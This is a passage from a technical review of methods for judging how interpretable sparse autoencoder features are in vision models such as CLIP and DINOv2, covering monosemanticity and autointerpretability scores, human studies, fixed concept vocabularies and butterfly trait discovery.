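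The comparison shows that features respond to a narrower range of images than neurons do, which is an advantage when interpreting a single image. But a neuron's strongest activations may still share a theme. A fairer test would compare only the images that activate each unit most strongly. Pach and colleagues collected suitable data, since their user study included some CLIP neurons, but they report agreement with the score for all pairs together, not how often people preferred a feature to a neuron.

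Ratios between these scores are also misleading. With DINOv2 as the measure of image similarity, the features in the equal-sized dictionary scored about 12 times as high as the neurons, but with CLIP they scored only 1.2 times as high. The two models differ mainly in the similarity they assign to unrelated images. The features closed 15 per cent of the gap between the neurons' score and a perfect 1 with DINOv2, and 21 per cent with CLIP.

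Klotz and colleagues tested whether the MonoSemanticity score depends on training. They compared trained dictionaries for CLIP with an untrained TopK autoencoder and with random activations, on both bird photographs and everyday scenes. The average score was nearly the same for all three, but the F1 of the best match with human annotations was clearly lower for both controls.

Other scores that don't use this kind of matching also had problems. One trains a predictor to relate features to concepts. It failed to separate the trained dictionaries from the controls on the bird images, though it did better on the everyday scenes. Another measures whether images keep the same nearest neighbours after encoding, and it was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

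A plausible reason is that an untrained feature still fires on images whose embeddings point in roughly the same direction, and such images tend to look alike. Much of the features' advantage over neurons may then come from sparsity, which an untrained TopK autoencoder also has. That doesn't explain the result for random activations, which should score no higher than the average pair of images. On the bird dataset, though, even the average pair shows two birds, so trained features have less room to score higher. Klotz and colleagues also note that the score was designed for individual features, not for rating a whole dictionary by its average.

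General features also lower the average, as Grandien and colleagues expected. An earlier version of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* includes a Matryoshka dictionary trained on photographs of plants and animals. The three features in its innermost, most general group had an average score of 0.06, compared with 0.24 for the outermost group. Replacing a feature for birds with features for individual species can therefore raise a dictionary's average.

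### Predicting activations from captions

Researchers who study language models often judge a feature by whether a written explanation of it predicts its activations. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted this autointerpretability score to images:

1. Divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid and have LLaVA write a caption for each square.
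2. Take the ten images that most activate a feature, and give a language model the captions and activations for five of them.
3. Ask the language model to explain in one sentence what the feature responds to.
4. Give it the explanation and the captions of ten more images, five from the top ten and five chosen at random, and ask it to predict the activation in every square.
5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

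A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the explanation is useless. As a control, they shuffled the captions for one dictionary, and the average score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the captions do carry information about what the features respond to.

An explanation can score well and still be questionable. In one example, the language model explained a feature as responding to green vegetation, and its predictions correlated at 0.76 with the real activations. However, one of the squares it had used to write the explanation showed blue sky and clouds, and the feature was as active there as on a curled green leaf.

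The researchers also compared the method with people, who explained two features and predicted their activations on 20 images. After removing six images on which the feature was inactive everywhere, the researchers found a correlation of 0.62 between the language model's scores and the participants' scores on the remaining 14. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be weak or strong. Two features are also too few to show whether the method ranks features in the same order as people would.

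They then trained 27 dictionaries, combining three types of autoencoder, three vision models and three image collections. All the dictionaries had 12,288 features and worked on patches. One type was built on matching pursuit. The table averages the nine dictionaries of each type:

| Type | Features active per patch | Average autointerpretability score | Average MonoSemanticity score |
|---|---|---|---|
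| ReLU | about 6,100 | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK | about 2,400 | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit | 100 | 0.35 | 0.006 |

Across the 27 dictionaries, the autointerpretability score did not correlate strongly with the MonoSemanticity score or with any standard measure, such as reconstruction quality or sparsity. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure without human annotations is enough to show that features are interpretable.

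They also emphasise how low the MonoSemanticity scores are. Individual dictionaries scored between 0.0004 and 0.106, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.6 for similar dictionaries trained on whole-image embeddings. The two sets of scores come from different formulas, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that patch-level features are far more polysemantic. Chiaburu and colleagues divide by the number of image pairs, as did an earlier version of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, whereas the final version divides by the total weight of the pairs.

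The difference is very large for sparse features. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on 100 of 10,000 images and 0 on the rest, and the 100 images have an average similarity of 0.8. Dividing by the total weight gives 0.8. Dividing by the number of pairs gives 0.00008, because 99.99 per cent of the pairs contribute nothing. A unit with an activation of 0.5 on every image would score about 40 times higher, at 0.003, if the average similarity of the dataset is 0.0135. When the formula divides by the number of pairs, a low score may simply mean that a feature is rare. This is consistent with the table, where the sparsest dictionaries have the lowest MonoSemanticity scores but the highest autointerpretability scores. It may also be one reason why the two measures don't agree.

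The ReLU and TopK dictionaries are also unusual in having thousands of active features per patch. The other patch-level dictionaries discussed so far have between about 6 and 700, so the poor results for ReLU and TopK are weak evidence about dictionaries with ordinary sparsity. The matching pursuit dictionaries have more typical sparsity, and their average correlation of 0.35 suggests that a one-sentence explanation captures part of what their features do. The correlation may be this low partly because the captions leave out visual detail.

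### Asking people where a feature is active

Human studies need controls as well. In a common test, people see images that strongly activate a unit and images that barely activate it, then choose which of two new images activates it more. People who guess should be right half the time. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* by replacing the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit.

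People still chose correctly 60.0 per cent of the time for a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, apparently because they could use the weakly activating images to rule out the wrong answer. In an earlier study, ResNet-50 had seemed more interpretable, with 83 per cent correct answers against 80 for the vision transformer, but the vision transformer did better relative to the new baselines.

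Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong answer. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where it responded, and a synthetic image that activated it. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image or described the feature in their own words. A click on a point with average activation scored 50, and a click on the strongest point scored 100. The researchers used CLIP to score how well each description matched the active parts of the images, where a score of about 0.19 would be expected by chance.

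The features came from TopK dictionaries trained on the final patch activations of six vision transformers. After quality checks, the analysis included 377 people and about 13,400 responses:

| Model | Click score | Fit of description | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on class labels, small | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
| Trained on class labels, base | 86.0 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
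| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 3.68 |

People scored well above 50 on the click task for every model, so they had clearly learned something about the features. They found CLIP and DINO features harder to interpret than those of the base-size model trained on class labels. They scored lowest on DINOv2 but were most confident about it, so a label that seems obvious from the top images may still be wrong.

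The best predictor of a model's scores was how concentrated its features' heatmaps were. This concentration had a correlation of 0.91 with the click score and 0.99 with the fit of the descriptions, although there are only six models. Accuracy on standard vision tasks did not predict either score. A feature that responds to a small, definite region is easier to point to and describe than one that responds to a large part of the scene.

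Random clicking scores below 50 on average when heatmaps are concentrated. For example, if a heatmap is so concentrated that its average activation lies at the 80th percentile, a random click scores 35 on average. Models with concentrated heatmaps therefore outperform random clicking by more than it appears from the table.

These results do not show that features are easier to interpret than neurons, because the study did not include neurons. It also selected the features that mattered most to the model's classification of 559 images, so they may be clearer than typical ones. In an earlier study, from 2024, Colin and colleagues found that people could interpret learned directions more easily than neurons. However, that study used convolutional networks.

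### Which studies include neurons

The main studies of vision models differ in what they compare features with, and in whether they use human labels:

| Study | Models | Features compared with | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | DINOv2 | neurons, random vectors | ImageNet classes, arranged in WordNet |
| Pach and colleagues | CLIP and three others | neurons | none |
| Joseph and colleagues | CLIP | neurons | none |
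| Beattie and colleagues | DINOv3 | *k*-means, PCA, SemiNMF | outlined objects and fish parts |
| Mencattini and colleagues | DINOv2 | other dictionaries, linear classifier | outlined objects |
| Klotz and colleagues | CLIP, DINOv2 | untrained autoencoder, random activations, linear classifier | bird attributes, object labels |
| Chiaburu and colleagues | DINOv2, SigLIP, a supervised transformer | other dictionaries | none |
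| Colin and colleagues | six vision transformers | features of other models | none, but people judged the features |

Only Olson and colleagues use human labels to compare sparse autoencoder features with a vision transformer's neurons. Their result favours features, but it covers only about one feature in a thousand, and the labels describe whole images. The studies that use images with outlined objects test labels most precisely, but their main results compare features with baselines other than neurons.

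Adding neurons to such a study would take little extra work. One could score all 1,024 neurons in the layer that Beattie and colleagues used on ADE20K, allowing each neuron to detect a concept through either high or low values. One could then repeatedly draw 1,024 random features from the trained autoencoder, score them in the same way, and do the same for an untrained autoencoder. If the trained features still scored higher than both the neurons and the untrained features, neither dictionary size nor sparsity alone could explain the difference.

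## Finding what the fixed vocabulary misses

Studies that compare features with outlined objects mostly search for the best feature for each concept, so most of the dictionary has no effect on their results. Let $s_{jc}$ be the score of feature $j$ for concept $c$, and $\tau$ the lowest acceptable score. For a dictionary of $m$ features and a vocabulary of $C$ concepts,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\#\{c : \max_j s_{jc} \ge \tau\}}{C}, \qquad \text{yield} = \frac{\#\{j : \max_c s_{jc} \ge \tau\}}{m}$$

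Even if each of the 150 classes is matched to its own feature, 16,234 of the dictionary's 16,384 features (over 99 per cent) are left over. These could be further detectors of the same classes, precise detectors of things that aren't on the class list, or noise.

Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, ran a test of this kind on a CLIP dictionary of 32,768 features. ConceptScope is a tool for finding biases in image collections, such as the beach that appears in about 75 per cent of ImageNet's pictures of leatherback sea turtles. For each of ADE20K's 150 classes, the test used the feature that best matched the class's outlines in training images. On new images, these features reached an average precision of 0.399, compared with 0.302 for the attention maps of a multimodal model, LLaVA-NeXT. The dictionary contains useful detectors, but the test leaves at least 32,618 features unexamined.

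### Allowing a feature to have no label

Finding the best concept for each feature covers the whole dictionary. But without a cutoff, each of the 150 classes is assigned to 109 features on average, and the list of labels looks the same whether the features are clear or meaningless.

Free descriptions can have the same problem. To name a feature, Choi and Lim showed GPT-4o the feature's top five images with the inactive regions masked, and asked for the shared concept in two or three words. They didn't give it the option of answering "none" if the images shared no concept.

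They removed many features beforehand because they noticed that unrelated concepts sometimes activate the same feature. They dropped features whose average activation over an image never exceeded 0.5, and features whose average over the whole collection exceeded 0.1. This left 3,103 features, about 9.5 per cent of the total.

Neither rule tests whether a feature has a clear meaning. The first also makes features for small objects less likely to pass. An image has 257 tokens, so a feature that fires on only five of them must have an average activation above 25.7 on those five to pass. Naming the 3,103 features cost about $7, and naming the whole dictionary would cost about $74 at the same rate, so cost is not a reason to leave out the rest.

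With a fixed vocabulary, one can set the rejection threshold using a control, for example by scoring the features of an untrained autoencoder against the same 150 classes and choosing the threshold that only 1 per cent of those features pass. About 164 of 16,384 trained features would then pass by chance. If 2,000 pass, roughly 8 per cent of the accepted labels are probably accidental, and the other 14,384 features count as "none of these".

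The rejected features include both those with no theme and those whose theme is missing from the list. A feature can even be rejected because the list has too many suitable words, as the checks on CLIP names showed with "blue", "blau" and "bleu". Someone has to look at the rejected features to find out what the vocabulary misses.

### Features finer than the labels

Some features respond to only part of what a label covers. Choi and Lim found separate features for commercial airplanes, military aircraft and jets, and others that depend on whether the airplane is landing or flying. They write that HU-MCD, which groups automatically outlined image regions, typically finds broader concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky".

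If the vocabulary has only the word "airplane", a feature for military aircraft can get the same score as a feature that mixes unrelated things. Suppose 1,000 patches show airplanes, and 200 of those show military ones:

| | Patches where it fires | Airplane patches among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft feature | 200 | 200 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Mixed feature | 1,000 | 333 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

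An F1 threshold of 0.4 rejects both features, and a threshold of 0.3 labels both "airplane". Precision and recall are more informative separately, because high precision with low recall suggests that a feature is more specific than the label. This pattern isn't proof, since a feature that fires on an arbitrary fifth of all airplane patches would have the same scores.

The finer names are also less certain than the broad ones. GPT-4o produced them from a few images, and no annotations separate the three kinds of airplane. "Jets" could include many commercial and military airplanes, so the names don't show that the features divide airplanes into three distinct groups.

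Choi and Lim checked the names by having LLaVA-NeXT describe the same features. The two models' descriptions had an average cosine similarity of 0.754 in CLIP's text space and 0.862 with an OpenAI embedding model. But the OpenAI model gave a similarity of 0.81 to "textured" and "knitted fringe", two descriptions of one feature that differ greatly in detail. The averages are therefore better evidence that the descriptions agree on the general subject than that they agree on finer distinctions.

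### How much of the image a feature depends on

A correct label can still omit something important. Ro and colleagues point out that a feature labelled "dog" may combine evidence from the whole animal or respond mainly to a local texture such as fur. They call this difference "information scope" and argue that researchers should describe it alongside a feature's meaning.

Their measure, the Contextual Dependency Score (CDS), is the one behind their earlier finding that some features' maps move when the crop shifts by one patch. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the activation maps of feature $j$ on the area that both crops share, each scaled to add up to 1, the score over its top five images is

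$$\mathrm{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{5D} \sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathrm{EMD}\big(M_1^{(i)}, M_2^{(i)}\big)$$

EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the smallest average distance that the activation has to move to turn one map into the other. $D$ is the diagonal of the shared area, which makes models with different patch grids comparable.

In the Base size of CLIP, the shared area is 13 by 13 patches, with a diagonal of 18.4. If a feature fires on a single patch in the first crop and on a patch five columns further along in the second, the distance is 5 and the score is 0.27. If the activation stays on the same part of the picture, the score is 0. Ro and colleagues set the cutoff for this model at 0.14, or an average move of about 2.6 patches.

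To see what the two groups of features contribute, they removed each group from the patch vectors and trained linear classifiers on what was left. These are the results for two CLIP models, with accuracy for ImageNet and mean IoU for ADE20K, both in per cent:

| Model and task | Nothing removed | High-CDS features removed | Low-CDS features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, ImageNet | 74.8 | 75.5 | 64.9 |
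| Base, ADE20K | 25.9 | 26.0 | 11.7 |
| Large (336-pixel images), ImageNet | 80.7 | 82.1 | 82.9 |
| Large (336-pixel images), ADE20K | 24.9 | 24.0 | 15.5 |

Outlining objects depends mostly on the low-CDS features, whose maps stay in place. DINOv2 showed the same pattern, scoring 25.3 per cent on ADE20K with all features, 26.1 without the high-CDS ones and 15.5 without the low-CDS ones. Part of the difference may come from group size, since both CLIP models in the table have more than twice as many low-CDS features as high-CDS ones.

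The ImageNet result for the large model is more surprising. Accuracy was highest with the low-CDS features removed, so what remained was enough to recognise the classes. Some of the information about class may lie in the high-CDS features, which a comparison with outlines would reject. But Ro and colleagues subtracted only what the low-CDS features reconstruct, so the remainder also contains the autoencoder's reconstruction error, about 11.5 per cent of the variance for this model.

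The CDS measures whether a feature's map moves, which is only indirect evidence of how much of the image the feature depends on. A feature that combines evidence from the whole dog could still fire on the dog in both crops and get a low score, just like a fur feature. The CDS is useful for finding features that masks can't label, but it may not distinguish these two. Tracing the activation back to the input patches, as CaFE does, shows more directly what each feature depends on.

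### Texture, written text and position

ADE20K's classes are objects and regions, so the dataset has no label for a texture such as the "knitted fringe" above. A dataset with texture labels, such as Broden, can supply some of the missing labels. When Choi and Lim chose the best feature for each annotated concept in six collections, the average F1 on new images was 0.83 for objects, 0.57 for textures and 0.55 for emotions, which scored lowest. Choi and Lim suggest that CLIP represents these specialised concepts less well. Feature splitting could also lower the scores, because the test allows only one feature per concept.

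Features that respond to written text are harder to recognise by the usual measures. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP's attention heads, the parallel units that make up a self-attention block. They used a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a later activation instead of reconstructing its input. Some of its features fire on images that have little in common except similar printed words, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor".

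Liu and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between each feature's images in CLIP's embedding space. Features that respond to text scored low, although their meaning is quite specific. The MonoSemanticity score rests on the same idea, so it could also make such features seem unclear. An object vocabulary would not help either, since it would match each feature to whatever objects carry the words.

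Joseph and colleagues found text features in an ordinary sparse autoencoder without needing a word for them. They added text to copies of ImageNet pictures and looked for the features in CLIP's last layer that distinguished the copies from the originals. Suppressing these features raised CLIP's scores on three benchmarks of images with misleading text, from 0.66 to 0.72, from 0.63 to 0.67 and from 0.54 to 0.79, so the features influence CLIP's answers. The altered images take the place of a label, so the method works only if someone already suspects that text matters.

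*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes several other kinds of feature in a dictionary for DINO. Some respond to boundaries, and others to three families of depth cues. "Elsewhere" detectors fire outside a particular object when that object is in the image. Such a detector would have an IoU of zero with the object's mask, even though it reliably indicates that the object is present.

The same work found features that are specific to register tokens and capture properties of the whole scene, such as lighting or motion blur. These features have no activation map to compare with a mask. Beattie and colleagues left out register tokens, so their ADE20K results can't include these features.

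*Into the Rabbit Hull* reports that positional information occupies a two-dimensional part of DINO's representation. This shows that the model encodes where a patch is, but not that any single feature represents a location such as the top left corner.

### Ranking features by a question

Researchers can also search a dictionary without a list of concepts, by looking for features that separate two groups of images. Beattie and colleagues tried this on *Heliconius* butterflies, in which different species have evolved almost identical wing patterns. Biologists already know some small differences between the mimics, so the team could check its results.

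They trained Matryoshka autoencoders with TopK on DINOv3 activations from about 24,800 butterfly images. After maximum pooling, they compared a subspecies of *Heliconius erato* with its mimic in *Heliconius melpomene*, using only the names of the subspecies and a score they call selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = 2\,\left|\frac{U}{n_1 n_2} - 0.5\right|$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of images of the two subspecies. $U$ is the number of pairs, with one image from each subspecies, in which the image of the first has the higher activation. Suppose a feature has activations of 5, 4 and 2 on three images of the first subspecies, and 3, 1 and 0 on three images of the second. The first has the higher activation in 8 of the 9 pairs, so the selectivity is 2 × (0.89 − 0.5), or 0.78. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means the feature is useless for telling the subspecies apart.

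A co-author with expertise in the wing patterns examined the five highest-ranked features for each of three pairs of mimics. In every pair, three to five of these features, including the top one, corresponded to known diagnostic traits. The traits included the fringe of the hindwing, the shape of the rays on the hindwing and the position of a red patch on the forewing. The ranking also exposed a labelling error, as the image labelled *melpomene* with the highest activation for the ray feature was actually an *erato*.

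The expert had to inspect only 15 features, so this is a practical way to search a large dictionary. The search recovered known traits but discovered no new ones. Beattie and colleagues say this explicitly and present the experiment as a test of the method. The features that didn't match a known trait are the obvious place to look for a new one, but they could also reflect differences in how the specimens were photographed or preserved.

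They don't report how the same expert would have rated neurons or randomly chosen features. A feature could also separate two subspecies by chance if there are very few photographs of them. With five images of each butterfly, a meaningless feature whose values are all different has a 0.8 per cent chance (2/252) of separating them perfectly. In a dictionary of 16,384 such features, about 130 would do so. With 20 images of each, the probability is practically zero.

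The ranking also doesn't name the features it finds, so someone who knew the butterflies still had to recognise what those features represented.

### Longer word lists and borrowed names

The simplest way to widen the vocabulary is to add words, as Qin and colleagues did with their list of 98,619. A longer list can make labels more specific, as the "bridge" example showed, but it needs a stricter threshold because every added word gives a meaningless feature another chance to match.

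Captions written by a language model aren't limited to a fixed list of concepts, but they often leave out the relevant detail. Choi and Lim had two multimodal models caption images from their six annotated collections, then had another model judge whether each caption implied the annotated concept. The average F1 was 0.43 for BLIP-2 and 0.58 for LLaVA-NeXT, compared with 0.72 for the best sparse autoencoder features. One caption described blond hair only as "light-colored", and another mentioned a man standing by a river but not that he was fishing. The comparison favours the features because Choi and Lim used labelled images to choose them and set their thresholds. Still, it shows that a caption can omit a concept that is present in both the image and the dictionary.

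A more ambitious approach borrows names from a language model's features. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) call their version VISTA in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*. It builds on multimodal models in which a small network, the projector, converts patch vectors from a vision encoder into inputs for a language model. Other researchers had already trained sparse autoencoders on the language model's activations for text, and descriptions of those autoencoders' features are available online.

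VISTA trains only the projector. Besides the usual loss for predicting the right text, it adds a penalty for visual tokens that the text autoencoder reconstructs badly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M} \big\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_l(e^l) - e^l \big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $e^l$ is a visual token's activation in layer $l$ of the language model, and $M$ is the set of layers where the penalty applies, usually the first five. A picture of a dog should then activate the text feature already described as "dog".

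To test this, Kravets and colleagues took the three most active text features for each image in each layer and asked another language model whether at least one of their descriptions fitted something visible in the image. With DINOv2 and a small Gemma 2 model, the success rate averaged over the layers was about three times as high with the penalty as without it. The test is lenient, since two of the three descriptions can be wrong and a broad one such as "animals" would count.

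Changing the features gives stronger evidence. In an image of a cat on a couch, Kravets and colleagues added the "dog" direction to the patches that showed the cat, and the model described a dog on the couch. Across 100 images, such replacements scored 1.46 out of 2, compared with 0.99 for the best method that used a vision autoencoder.

Whether the labels fall in the right place depends strongly on the vision encoder. Kravets and colleagues checked whether the patch that most activated an object's text feature lay inside the human-drawn box around that object. With the small Gemma model, it did in 92.7 per cent of cases for DINOv2 and 20.1 per cent for CLIP. Larger language models improved CLIP's result, but it remained well below DINOv2's.

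Kravets and colleagues note that VISTA needs a sparse autoencoder for the particular language model, and that rare visual concepts may activate broader, less precise text features. The second limit means that VISTA also has a fixed, though large, vocabulary. A text dictionary is unlikely to have a separate feature for the fringe on one butterfly's hindwing. The penalty might make such details harder to find, because it trains the projector to express images through features learned from text.

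VISTA avoids training a CLIP or DINO dictionary, so it also can't be used to identify what the unlabelled features in an existing dictionary represent.

### Why a fixed vocabulary is still useful

One can reply that a fixed vocabulary makes two dictionaries' scores comparable when both are tested on the same annotated images, and that it lets anyone check whether a label is wrong. Open descriptions make comparing and checking much harder. If one dictionary has a feature called "textured" and another has one called "knitted fringe", the names alone don't show which is the better detector, or whether they detect different things.

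This is a good argument for using a fixed vocabulary to measure coverage, but not for treating coverage as a measure of the whole dictionary or a low score as proof that a feature is meaningless.

A comparison between dictionaries holds only for the chosen list of concepts. A dictionary with features for individual dog breeds can score lower than one with a general dog feature if the list contains only "dog", and higher if it contains the breeds. In Klotz and colleagues' experiments, the best dictionary size differed between bird attributes and everyday objects.

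A study that uses a fixed vocabulary can estimate what the vocabulary misses by having people inspect a random sample of features. Suppose they inspect 200 of 16,384 features and find a clear theme in 120, of which only 30 have an accepted label. The estimated label yield is then 15 per cent, give or take 5 points, while about 60 per cent of features have a clear theme, give or take 7 points. The 45-point difference estimates how much the vocabulary misses. People can also see themes that aren't there, so the sample should include features from an untrained autoencoder, without the raters knowing which are which.

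Researchers can add any new theme they find to the vocabulary. For example, if a feature appears to respond to a pale hindwing fringe, they can mark that fringe on new photographs and score the feature against the marks, as they would for any other label.
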